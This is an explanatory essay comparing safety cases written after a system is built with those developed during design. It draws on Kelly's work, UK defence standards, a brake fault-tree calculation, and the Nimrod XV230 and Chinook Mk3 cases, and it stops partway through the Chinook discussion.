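# Safety cases written after a system is built, compared with safety cases developed alongside its design

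## What a safety case is and when it can be written

A safety case is an organised argument for why a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting, together with the evidence behind it. Companies in the nuclear, oil and gas, rail, aviation and defence industries write them, usually for a regulator or customer who must decide whether the system may operate. Britain has the longest record of using them.

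Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Under the older approach, regulators wrote detailed rules, such as construction codes, and an operator claimed safety by pointing to the rules it had met. Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York, did much to shape how engineers now write safety cases. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, points out that the firms behind disasters such as Piper Alpha did have safety standards, but their designers and operators had failed to show that they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly. A safety case regime makes them responsible for showing this.

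The definition of a safety case doesn't specify when developers should write one. Many engineers think a case written after the system is built can only justify the existing design, while one begun early can still lead to changes in it. Developers of AI models have recently started using safety cases and face the same question of timing.

### The case, the report and the risks they cover

The British armed forces buy equipment under Standard 00-056. Its current edition, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to hold for a stated application in a stated environment. The last condition matters because almost anything is unsafe in the wrong use. Kelly illustrates this by inviting readers to try arguing that a house-brick is safe.

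Argument and evidence are separate parts of a safety case. Kelly reviewed a number of industrial safety cases and found that their writers tended to neglect the argument. They supplied hundreds of pages of failure tables without explaining how the tables related to the system's safety. He notes that a company may have a document titled "Safety Case" that does not amount to one.

A safety case report summarises the safety case at one point in time. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, describes the case itself as the whole justification together with all the test reports, validation reports and design information behind it. The date of a report therefore does not show how long the case has been in development. A team that issues its first report a month before a ship enters service may have been building the case for eight years or for five weeks.

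A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a winch that could trap a sailor's hand. The hazard log is a running record of a system's hazards and what the project has done about each.

British law requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), not to zero. This means weighing each risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The Ministry of Defence explains how the test works at different levels of risk in the first part of the same standard. If a risk is intolerable, the project must reduce it regardless of effort or expense. If it is broadly acceptable, following good practice and current codes is enough. Between these levels, the project must keep reducing the risk until it can show that the trouble, time and money needed for the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

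Because the test of reasonable practicability weighs cost against risk, its result can depend on when the analysis is done. A change that costs little during design may cost a great deal after the machines are delivered, so a measure that was once reasonably practicable may no longer be, even though the hazard is the same.

### Three issues of one safety case

A staged safety case is one that a project begins with the requirements and reissues as the design develops. The best-known scheme comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), usually cited as Defence Standard 00-55, which replaced an interim version of 1991. The Ministry of Defence confined this standard to software and left the safety of the whole system to a wider safety case, but the scheme transfers easily. Kelly summarises its three issues:

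- The preliminary safety case follows the definition and review of the system requirements.
- The interim safety case follows the initial design and the first validation work.
- The operational safety case comes just before the system enters service, with complete evidence that it meets its requirements.

*Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) reports that the Ministry declared the standard obsolete on 29 April 2005, expecting the general standard 00-056 to replace it. That did not work, engineers kept downloading the old text in large numbers, and the Ministry decided to bring it back.

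The preliminary issue of the safety case is written before there is a detailed design to analyse or anything to test. Kelly acknowledges this difficulty, but argues that much safety work can come before detailed design. By then the project can have a safety plan that assigns roles and procedures, and a list of the standards that apply. Engineers can go through a top-level sketch of the system and ask what harm would follow if each function failed. They can then rate the hazards for severity and likelihood, and use the ratings to set targets, such as a maximum rate for a particular kind of failure.

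A preliminary case assembled from this material has the same headings as the final one, with plans where the results will go. Under risk reduction, the engineers write how they intend to tackle each hazard, and under analysis and test, they write what evidence they expect to produce. The immediate use is to get the customer or regulator to agree, at least informally, that this kind of argument would satisfy them if the engineers produced the expected evidence. In the longer term, designers benefit from knowing the safety requirements before they commit to a layout.

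In *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, Kelly, Bate and colleagues describe a preliminary safety case for a new kind of aero-engine controller. Conventional controllers used one central computer wired directly to every sensor and actuator. The new design spread the work over several processors on a shared data line. It was expected to reduce cost and weight, but certifiers were bound to examine it closely. The team started from the accepted rate of aircraft loss through engine failure, about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and allotted a tenth of it, 10⁻⁶, to the control system. They then listed the claims that would have to be true for the controller to stay within that limit, and the evidence that would support each one. For example, to show that the timing requirements were right, they planned to draw on requirements already proven in more than ten million hours on similar engines, and to add simulation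 and engine trials.

The early safety case changed the design in one small way. The controller would be unsafe if it ran out of processing capacity, and the team had learned from experience that early estimates of capacity are often wrong and lead to rework. So they made the architecture expandable, with room to add further groups of processors with little effort. Kelly and colleagues describe only the plan, so we can't tell from their account whether this made the finished controller any safer.

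The interim case replaces intentions with knowledge of the actual design, and the operational case adds evidence about the system as built and tested. Some industries need more stages. An aircraft project may have to present an extra safety case before flight trials, and the operators of the Sizewell B nuclear power station presented cases before loading fuel, before first generating power and before sending power to the national grid. Engineers call a stage a hold point if the project cannot go past it until a reviewer or regulator accepts its safety case.

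### When the Ministry of Defence expects a report

The Ministry of Defence's current guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), lists ten occasions on which a major project should typically produce a report: approval of the outline business case, approval of the full business case, clearance for demonstration trials, completion of the major aspects of the design, commitment to production, clearance for acceptance and user trials, introduction to service, any significant change to the design or its condition, any significant change in how the forces use it, and disposal. The first four occur by the time the project fixes its design baseline.

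The Ministry also considers it a valid outcome for a report to conclude that the system is not safe enough. It leaves the duty holder, the person legally accountable for operating the system safely, to decide whether to use it. It adds that such a conclusion ought to come early, before the project has spent much time and money on something that will never be adequately safe.

Who can act on an early conclusion is less clear. In older guidance, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Cases During the Project Life Cycle* (2011), a table sets out the purpose of each report and names the people outside the project who could block the next activity once the project leader had signed it off. Its main entries come down to this:

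| Stage | What the report had to establish | Who could block the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Gate, the first approval | The project understands the potential risks and has a strategy for them | Nobody |
| Study of a single option | Whether that option can be tolerably safe | Nobody |
| Main Gate, approval of the chosen option | The project can manage the risks it has identified | Nobody |
| Demonstration trials | The trials have an adequate and known level of safety | Trials authorities |
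| System acceptance | The system meets the safety parts of its requirements | The customer for the equipment |
| Introduction to service | The complete system is safe within defined limits | Release-to-service authorities, the nuclear regulator or some naval authorities |

Specialists and independent auditors from outside the project reviewed the reports in the early stages, and the project leader had to take account of their recommendations. But the officials who scrutinised the business case at both gates saw only a short summary of the safety case report, and nobody outside the project held a veto until there was hardware to try out. Under the 2011 rules, then, the safety case was least binding when the design was easiest to change.

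A retrospective safety case is one that engineers first compile after the design is fixed or the system is in use. A legacy system is one that was already in service when somebody first asked for a safety case. In these situations, the 2024 guidance calls for a safety appraisal. The team reviews the likely risks from the top down, using accident and defect records and even anecdotal evidence, checks whether existing precautions match them, and writes a safety case report from the results. The Ministry expects most, and probably all, of the hazards to be known by then. But the safety case for the Nimrod patrol aircraft missed the key dangers, according to the official review that Hawkins quotes.

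### The argument against writing late

Kelly's 2003 paper contains the standard statement of what goes wrong when a project leaves the safety case until analysis and development are complete.

One problem with writing the safety case late is that engineers may have to redesign the system when they find they cannot make a satisfactory safety argument for it. Kelly reports that in extreme cases, companies have had to discard finished products and develop them again.

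Writing the safety case late also weakens its argument, because the writers have to defend a design they could not influence. A designer who thinks about the argument early can add a feature that rules out a failure, such as a physical barrier, and then cite it in the case. Without such a feature, someone writing the case later tends to rely on calculations that the failure is improbable, which reviewers often find less convincing.

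The remaining problem with writing a safety case after the system is built is that some of the reasoning behind the design is lost. Engineers make hundreds of choices with safety in mind, and the best time to record their reasons is when they make them. Years later, some of the engineers have left and some of the reasons have been forgotten. In an earlier paper, *Safety Case Development*, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid of the same York group describe how, in practice, a few key people know why the system is safe but their assumptions are never written down.

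In 2008 Kelly named a worse problem, the "apologetic safety case", whose writers avoid uncomfortable truths about the system so that nobody has to face redesign. The idea shows how the first two problems are connected. When a late safety case uncovers a serious shortfall, people must choose between an expensive redesign and arguing that the shortfall is tolerable, usually with a schedule to keep. Similarly, Hawkins argues that after-the-fact assurance worsens confirmation bias, the habit of collecting evidence for a conclusion one has already reached, by adding to the pressure to show that the system is safe.

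Kelly's list includes belated redesign, though, which is a change to the design. A late safety case can therefore lead to a system being altered or even cancelled, if somebody is willing to pay for that or has the power to make the developer pay. So the list, taken literally, does not support the slogan that a late case can only justify what is there. It supports the weaker and more believable claim that acting on bad news is more expensive, and so less likely, when the case is late.

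The evidence for this argument was thin in 2003. Kelly remarks that few practitioners are prepared to publicise failures of this sort. He takes his three drawbacks from a 1996 conference paper by R. J. Cullen, and his one example, a Sellafield plant that was repeatedly redesigned, also comes from Cullen. Wilson and colleagues in the York group complained that companies treated the safety case as a "post-construction presentation concern", but they also wrote that the skill of safety engineers normally produced sound cases, if not obviously compelling ones. They thought the faults they listed mainly added cost, with some risk of errors being introduced during later maintenance.

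Writing a safety case early also creates a difficulty, because the writer has a conclusion to protect before any tests have been run. In Kelly's outline, the conclusions section of a preliminary case gives the project's key reasons for believing the system will be safe and the results it expects from the tests. Writing early gives a project time to act on unwelcome results, but it does not make anyone look for them. Hawkins recommends stopping after each step of the argument to look for ways it could be false. In its 2024 guidance, the Ministry likewise asks projects to try to refute their own safety case throughout the life of the system.

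### A brake control unit in numbers

An aircraft fault tree in Kelly's 2011 slides illustrates the difference in cost. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Here the event is the loss of all wheel braking without warning to the crew, and its probability must stay below 5 × 10⁻⁷ on a five-hour flight.

The aircraft has a normal, an alternate and an emergency brake system. The analysts treat the emergency system and the warning as certain to fail, and allow the alternate system a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻³. Dividing the requirement by that figure gives the normal system an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

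The normal system can fail if it loses its hydraulic supply, if its own hydraulic components fail, or if the electronic control unit stops commanding the brakes. Each of these has a failure budget of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The small remainder covers a loss of electrical power to the whole brake control system, which the analysts estimate at 10⁻⁷ from historical data.

Now the control unit. Its allotted failure rate is 1.15 × 10⁻³ per hour, so over five hours:

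1.15 × 10⁻³ × 5 = 5.75 × 10⁻³

That is about 174 times the budget. Carried back up the tree, a single control unit gives a probability of roughly 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for the loss of all braking, 58 times what the requirement permits. With two units, either of which can command the brakes, both have to fail:

(5.75 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁵

Two units barely meet the budget of 3.30 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying rate by time slightly overstates each unit's chance of failure, and squaring the result gives 3.306 × 10⁻⁵, just over the budget. The exact formula, 1 − e^(−0.00575), gives 3.29 × 10⁻⁵ when squared, just under it. Such simplifications are harmless if engineers record them. Wilson and colleagues found that engineers often did not, and that reviewers then had to work out the formula again when the data changed.

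If the finding comes while the aircraft exists only as drawings, the designer adds a second box, reserves space and weight for it, draws another set of cables and tells the supplier to quote for two units per aircraft. This costs money, but nobody has to undo anything.

In a finished aircraft, the same finding means that engineers have to find room in a bay already filled by other equipment, open the structure to run new wiring, repeat tests, rewrite maintenance manuals and take every delivered aircraft out of use during the work. The ALARP test becomes easier to pass without the change, because the second unit now costs more to add and brings less benefit, since fewer years of service remain in which it could prevent an accident.

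Someone writing the safety case late could also make the single-unit aircraft meet its requirement on paper without changing the aircraft. The fault tree takes no credit for the emergency brakes, so the writer could claim that they would fail only 1.7 per cent of the times the crew needed them. The claim might be true, but it would use up a safety margin that the original analysts deliberately left untouched. It would also rely on a probability in place of a second control unit, which is the weakening of the argument that Kelly warned about.

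The two-unit solution also has a weakness, because squaring the probability is valid only if the units fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. The tree has a separate entry for one shared cause, the power supply. It leaves out other possible causes, such as a connector that lets in water, a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice, or a programming error in software that both units run. A second unit does not help with the programming error because, as Kelly and colleagues note of their engine controller, replicating identical functions does not protect against design errors.

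Very little sharing is enough to break the budget. If one failure in a hundred takes out both units together, the probability of losing both becomes:

0.01 × 5.75 × 10⁻³ + (0.99 × 5.75 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 9.0 × 10⁻⁵

That is 2.7 times the allowance, and it puts the whole aircraft more than 50 per cent over its requirement. Even if only one failure in a thousand is shared, the pair exceeds its allowance by about 17 per cent.

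Wilson and colleagues use nearly the same example. They write that a design with two parallel channels is sufficient if the channels fail independently, which must be shown by a common mode failure analysis, a search for single causes that would disable both. Much of this search depends on details that a preliminary safety case cannot contain, such as where the cables run and who writes the software. At the preliminary stage, independence is a requirement on the design, which engineers can check against real drawings by the interim stage. If they find that both sets of cables pass through the same duct, they can still move one.

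## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case compiled after thirty years of flying

The Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, had fuel pipes and a very hot air duct in the same compartment. Engineers could have moved them easily during design, but work on the safety case began only in 2001, when the aircraft had been in service for more than thirty years. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died, the British forces' largest loss of life in a single incident since the Falklands War of 1982.

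The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine the wider causes of the aircraft's loss. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he condemned the safety case and concluded that a good one, compiled just as late, would have saved the aircraft.

### Fuel and hot air in one compartment

The Nimrod was derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner, and XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter service, in October 1969. In the executive summary of his review, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave identifies three design flaws, dating from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, that played a crucial part in the loss of XV230.

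The original flaw was the cross-feed duct, which the manufacturer Hawker Siddeley fitted so that hot air from a running engine could start another. The duct ran through the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment low in the fuselage that also contained fuel pipes and the couplings between them. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling pack that drew its air from the same duct. According to a post in the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod Airworthiness*, the duct then had to be full of hot air whenever the pack was running, which exposed the fuel system to the heat for much longer. In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, which gave fuel a new way to escape.

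In his speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) put the temperature of the pipes at 400 degrees. In laboratory tests, jet fuel can ignite without a spark at little more than 200 degrees Celsius, so fuel leaking onto bare metal could start a fire. The bay had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not get into it.

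Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, but they had photographs and recording equipment from the crash site. The military Board of Inquiry identified the hot duct as the source of ignition, and British and American accident investigators confirmed its main conclusions. The source of the fuel is less certain. Haddon-Cave thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source and a leaking coupling the second most likely. He thought it much less likely that the duct itself had failed and damaged a coupling.

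A preliminary safety case written in the 1960s could have dealt with only one of the three flaws, the duct, because nobody had yet designed the cooling pack or the refuelling equipment. To catch the other two, the manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence would have had to reopen the safety case for each modification. Both modifications were good opportunities to do so, because engineers were already drawing new pipework and could have checked what lay next to it.

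### How the hazard became "Tolerable"

New regulations in September 2002 made a safety case compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had started the year before and continued until 2005. BAE Systems, the company that had absorbed the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the group within the Ministry of Defence that supported the aircraft in service, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave says BAE Systems charged several hundred thousand pounds for its work.

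BAE Systems listed the fire hazard as H73 but did not assess it properly. When the company handed over its work in 2004, 40 per cent of the hazards were still "Open" (work on them was unfinished) and 30 per cent were "Unclassified" (they had no risk rating). H73 was both, so the two groups overlap and their percentages cannot be added to get the total unresolved. For many of the unresolved hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

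Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The customer could have learned this from the reports, but the project team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave later told the nuclear engineers that the handover took place in a PowerPoint session.

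The project team then had to rate the outstanding hazards itself. Its leader, George Baber, told the inquest into the deaths that a possible explosion in the dry bay had been graded "improbable". Army Technology reported that he thought it deserved a higher grade, which would have led to further action. According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, the meeting took place in August 2004. The team categorised H73 as "Tolerable".

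Even a tolerable risk has to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the rating should have led to an assessment of what it would cost to reduce the risk further. The obvious measure to consider was a fire suppression system for the bay. Haddon-Cave points out that the safety case did not address the lack of one.

In November 2004 the hot-air duct that fed the cooling pack ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was not yet finished, so the project team could still have compared its ratings with an actual failure of the duct. Haddon-Cave wrote that the incident should have been a "wake up call".

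### The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave attributes much of this carelessness to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. When people already believe an aircraft is safe, they see an open entry in a hazard list as a gap in the documents and naturally respond by filling in the form.

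Thirty years of flying is real evidence about safety, but it is weaker than it sounds. Take an imaginary fleet of 30 aircraft, each flying 500 hours a year for thirty years without a fire of this kind. That makes 450,000 hours. If such fires occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the fleet's record:

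λ = 3.0 ÷ 450,000 ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

Kelly and colleagues allowed their engine controller a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The imaginary fleet's record of no fires would be compatible with a fire rate more than six times as high. To show a rate of 10⁻⁶ with the same confidence, the fleet would need to fly three million hours without a fire.

The calculation also assumes that the aircraft and its use stayed the same, but both changed on the Nimrod. In 2004 the permanent refuelling equipment was about fifteen years old, so only half of the imaginary fleet's hours would have been flown with it, and the limit would double to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. If a tenth of those hours were on flights that included refuelling, only 22,500 hours would be relevant and the limit would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. These numbers are invented, but such changes would also raise the limit for the real Nimrod, which the RAF was using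 more heavily from the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

The real record was not clean either. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm. Haddon-Cave calls this "the normalization of deviance", in which people get used to a fault because nothing terrible has followed from it yet. Managers relied on the aircraft's history as a reason for confidence, but he adds in chapter 13 of his review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, that they did not monitor trends in the leaks or analyse past failures of the ducts.

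### Criticisms that concern lateness

Haddon-Cave lists twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Most could occur at any stage of a project. For example, the documents are too long, the language is obscure, the cost is out of proportion to the risk, trivial hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors check the process but ignore the substance. Only two of the twelve refer specifically to legacy systems.

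He calls one of them "archaeology". The writers of a late safety case dig out design and compliance documents from decades ago and assemble them into the case somebody should have written at the time. This takes a lot of work, and the result describes the aircraft its designers intended to build. The documents may also be incomplete. The forum post about the cooling pack says some of the records in which the Ministry and the manufacturer cleared the original design are missing.

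Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, whose advice Haddon-Cave endorses, considered it counter-productive to "reverse engineer" the missing safety case. They recommended that the writers of a legacy case start from how people operate the system now, look for hazards, check whether the existing controls are adequate and decide where remedial action is most urgent. This advice partly answers one of Kelly's objections to late safety cases, that the reasons behind the design are lost. Someone deciding whether a hot duct is dangerous can inspect the bay and read the defect reports without knowing why a designer put the duct there in 1969. The lost reasons still matter when somebody wants to modify the aircraft, because a feature that looks pointless may be there to prevent an accident.

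The other criticism is that safety cases for old aircraft describe them "as designed" and leave out deterioration and maintenance problems. This was a serious omission for the Nimrod, because seals and couplings wear out and a leaking coupling was one of the suspected sources of fuel. But a late safety case can take age into account, because its writers can examine worn parts instead of having to predict how they will wear, as a designer must.

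The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has found the same fault in the nuclear industry. In a guide for its inspectors, it reports that safety cases for ageing plants are sometimes based on the plant as it was built and take too little account of degradation and modifications.

Haddon-Cave also criticises safety cases for becoming "self-fulfilling prophesies", meaning that the writers argue for safety and do not examine why a hazard might make the system unsafe. The fault is more tempting with old equipment, though it also occurs with new. An adverse conclusion about a design that exists only on paper means more drawings, while one about an aircraft in daily use may mean grounding a fleet that commanders need. The same pressure produces Kelly's "apologetic safety case".

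ONR describes nuclear companies that make a decision and then "tag on" an argument that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. It has also seen them use probability calculations based on poor data to justify doing nothing. It advises inspectors to assume that a plant is unsafe until someone proves it safe. A company can make these mistakes on a new project too. An argument written after a decision is late for that decision, even if the rest of the plant is still being designed.

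Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change the attitude towards them, because their purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. Each type of aircraft would have one concise risk case for its whole life. The armed forces or their regulator would write it themselves, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. He wanted to keep the method, which he called invaluable if properly used.

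The new name, "risk case", did not catch on. The Ministry created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which DE&S, the Ministry's equipment and support organisation, counts among the most significant outcomes of the review, but the regulator's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the term "safety case". The Ministry's general definition also still requires an argument that a system "is safe", where Kelly and McDermid wanted an argument that "the risks are controlled". Their change seems more useful than a new name because it affects what the writers have to demonstrate. A team already convinced that the Nimrod was safe could have written a risk case with the same assumption.

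### Whether a better late case would have worked

Haddon-Cave called the safety case the "best opportunity to capture the serious design flaws in the Nimrod". He concluded that if the people compiling it had used proper skill and care, they would have identified and dealt with the fire risks from the duct and the refuelling equipment, and XV230 would not have been lost.

This is a judgement about events that did not happen, and he made it knowing how the aircraft had caught fire. After an accident, one hazard in a long list looks far more important than it did before. Baber, for example, told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly if his team had known in 2004 what it knew by the time of the hearing.

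But H73 was already on the list, and the team needed no advanced analysis to see that fuel couplings should not be next to a pipe at 400 degrees, so the judgement does not depend on their making a remarkable discovery. Baber himself called the arrangement a "fundamental design flaw".

A careful team in 2004 might have missed the refuelling overflow, since Haddon-Cave relied partly on new evidence when he named it as the most probable source of fuel. But the duct was the source of ignition whichever way the fuel escaped, so making the duct safe would have protected the aircraft even from an overflow that nobody had predicted.

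It was too late to change the Nimrod's layout cheaply, but the operator of a finished aircraft can still restrict the use of a system in flight, replace worn parts, inspect them more often or install fire protection. After the accident, the Ministry took many steps to deal with the fleet's problems, and Nimrods continued to fly. The coroner recommended grounding them until certain repairs were complete. Haddon-Cave disagreed, saying that the coroner had misunderstood the ALARP test. They differed over how much the Ministry had to do at once, but both assumed that an old aircraft could be made safer.

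If Haddon-Cave is right, a late safety case can do more than justify what is already there. The Nimrod's did only that, but a better one could have changed how the RAF equipped, maintained or flew the aircraft. There is still a strong argument for starting early. A good safety case in 2004 would have protected the crew of XV230, but crews had been flying with the hot duct since 1969 and with the permanent refuelling equipment since about 1989. They were exposed to a risk that engineers could have removed more cheaply at the time.

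Haddon-Cave's finding is also weak evidence of how retrospective safety cases usually turn out, since he studied the Nimrod's because people had died. Nobody holds a public inquiry when a late safety case leads to new couplings and no accident follows.

### Outsourcing, savings and careless work

Several other things went wrong at the same time, and any of them could also spoil a safety case started early in a project.

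In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that the Ministry had "entirely outsourced" the Nimrod safety case to the manufacturer. His own executive summary more precisely attributes the third phase to the Ministry's project team. BAE Systems left hazard H73 unassessed, but the civil servants and officers on that team made the final mistake by rating it as tolerable. Bringing the work in-house, as he recommended, would not have been enough without people who had the time and skill to do it.

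The choice of contractor also created a conflict of interest. BAE Systems had inherited the designs of Hawker Siddeley and British Aerospace, so the Ministry was paying it to look for faults in its own product. The same conflict arises with new equipment, where the designer normally writes much of the safety case.

Outsourcing also did harm by leaving out the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew that it existed. This wasted an advantage that a late safety case has over one for a new design, because after thirty years of flying there were experienced people to consult who knew where the Nimrod leaked. Railway companies had made a similar mistake. Haddon-Cave quotes an inspector who told the Ladbroke Grove train crash inquiry that using outside consultants to produce safety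 cases was "completely ineffective".

After a defence review in 1998, the organisation responsible for supporting in-service equipment also had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent over about five years. A former senior officer quoted in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* recalled that ambitious officers had once needed to master airworthiness, but by 2004 needed to master their budgets. The chapter treats the cuts and constant reorganisation as a significant cause of the loss. Baber and a colleague were so occupied with savings and reorganisation that they gave the safety case less attention than it needed.

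In July 1998, several years before the safety case was finished, a team reviewing the airworthiness of the Nimrod fleet warned the Ministry of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and the demands of keeping an old aircraft flying. Notes of a meeting that September show that people in the Ministry dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

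Most of this pressure would have affected a new aircraft just as badly, but one part related to the Nimrod's age. The replacement aircraft was years late, so the old ones had to stay in service beyond their planned retirement. Haddon-Cave thinks that without the delay, XV230 would probably not have been flying in September 2006.

An extension of this kind can undermine an ALARP judgement without anyone noticing. When the Ministry of Defence decides how much study an old system needs, it treats the risk over the system's remaining service life as an important factor. Suppose a modification is worth making for an aircraft with ten years left, but not for one with two. If the aircraft's retirement is postponed two years at a time, reviewers can reject the modification each time, and the aircraft flies for ten years without it.

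Much of the failure was due to bad work. BAE Systems made errors of fact, analysis and risk rating. The project team gave the job to a relatively junior person without enough supervision and did not follow its own safety plan. QinetiQ never clarified its role. The people running the safety case regime were also new to it. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, an account of the review by the consultancy Risktec, points out that the military had introduced safety cases only in 2002, but adds that industries with longer experience had struggled with them too.

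One accident is not enough to determine how much each of these causes contributed, but the "safe anyway" assumption depended most on the safety case being written late. A new project could not have relied on it, because a new aircraft has no thirty-year flying record. The assumption also made the other faults more dangerous because it gave everyone a reason not to look for them.

### The Ministry's rule for legacy equipment

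The Ministry's current rule, in section 12.2.13 of procedure SMP12 (July 2024 edition), calls for a safety appraisal when a legacy system has no safety case.

In the same rule, the Ministry of Defence expects "the majority, and most likely all" of the hazards to have been identified by this stage, and measures to have been taken to control them. The same sentence appears in MOD's *SMP12* (2007), issued that November, fourteen months after the loss of XV230 and before the Nimrod Review appeared. The wording around it has since become slightly weaker, from an appraisal that "is to be undertaken" in 2007 to one that "should be undertaken" in 2024.

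The prediction was wrong for the Nimrod's most important hazard. Haddon-Cave says that the design flaws had "lain dormant for years" before work on the safety case began. BAE Systems then listed the fire hazard, but this did not control it, and the project team's rating removed the reason to try. Controlling the "majority" of hazards is also little reassurance, because a single uncontrolled hazard can destroy the aircraft even if the team has identified and controlled 99 others.

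The prediction is least reliable for hazards that arise from where things are placed. A fuel coupling and a hot duct may each be acceptable on their own, but MOD's *Zonal Hazard Analysis* warns that a system with a fairly low risk in isolation can become more dangerous when it is installed next to another. Engineers can look for such hazards with a zonal analysis, in which they go through the aircraft compartment by compartment and ask what each item could do to its neighbours. If nobody has done this on an old aircraft, a hazard like the Nimrod's can remain even after specialists have checked every system separately.

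The Ministry's other instructions are better suited to an aircraft like the Nimrod. A project must produce a record of the hazards whether or not the prediction is correct. It should also consult accident and defect records, which in the Nimrod's case would have led it to the history of fuel leaks.

The rules on keeping a safety case up to date have also improved. The 2007 edition called for regular reviews, and for a revision after any change to the equipment that the safety case did not already cover. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence added a longer list of events that should prompt a revision, including information from accidents and inspections, changes in how the forces use the system, and use beyond the system's original design life. The ruptured duct on XV227, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the Nimrod's delayed retirement would each have been a reason to revise the safety case.

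A team that follows the present rule is therefore told first that somebody has probably found the hazards already, and then how to check whether this is true. At Kinloss, checking would have meant asking maintenance crews about fuel leaks and looking at what ran through the bay where the fuel collected.

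## The Chinook Mk3 helicopters: finished aircraft whose safety could not be shown

By December 2001 Boeing had delivered eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters that Britain had ordered for its special forces. They met the contract, but they spent most of the next eight years in storage because the Ministry of Defence could not show that their cockpit software was safe. Officials withheld approval from helicopters that may have had nothing wrong with them, whereas the people who compiled the Nimrod's safety case had cleared a dangerous aircraft.

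### A cockpit that no other Chinook had

In July 1995 the Ministry decided that eight of the 14 Chinooks it was buying should have longer range, night vision sensors and better navigation. The eight were to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998. *Battlefield Helicopters* (Bourn, 2004), by Sir John Bourn, then head of the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, explains how the trouble began.

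The displays for the weather radar and other planned equipment turned out not to fit in the existing cockpit. The Royal Netherlands Air Force flew Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the Ministry could not afford one within the project's budget. It settled on a hybrid that kept parts of the old analogue cockpit and added new digital systems and displays. Army Technology reports that the Ministry later denied trying to save money. That denial is hard to reconcile with Bourn's account, in which the Ministry ruled out the Dutch cockpit because of its cost.

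Officials expected to base the safety case on the cockpit's similarity to that of the Dutch Chinook, so the contract did not require anyone to analyse the software's code and documents against British defence standards. But no other Chinook had the Mk3's hybrid layout, so the comparison could not support the safety case.

The Ministry had therefore thought about the safety argument early, but it made the mistake of not testing it while there was still time to change the design or the contract. In a staged safety case, the interim version would have been the natural point to compare the two cockpits item by item.

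### The evidence that was missing

A pilot in cloud cannot see the horizon and has to trust the instruments. A screen that shows a believable but wrong angle of bank is more dangerous than a blank one, because the crew will notice a blank screen, but the pilot may follow a wrong reading into the ground. The safety case needed evidence that the Mk3's software would not display such an error.

British standards called for analysis of the source code (the program as programmers write it) and its documentation. Analysts trace how each piece of data reaches the display and look for conditions that would make the result wrong. They can find such a condition without flying the aircraft, even if it would occur only once in many years of flying.

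The Ministry had not secured the right to see the code. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), the committee's chairman, Edward Leigh, called buying the helicopters without that right an "appalling decision". According to Army Technology, Boeing refused to hand over the code when the Ministry later asked for it. Before signing, a buyer can make access a condition of the sale and threaten to go elsewhere. After taking delivery of eight helicopters, the Ministry had much less to bargain with. By 2004, however, one of the main avionics contractors had offered access to some of its data.

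Bourn warned that even with access, the analysis would be slow and expensive and could still fail, because the older software in the cockpit did not suit the techniques analysts needed to use.

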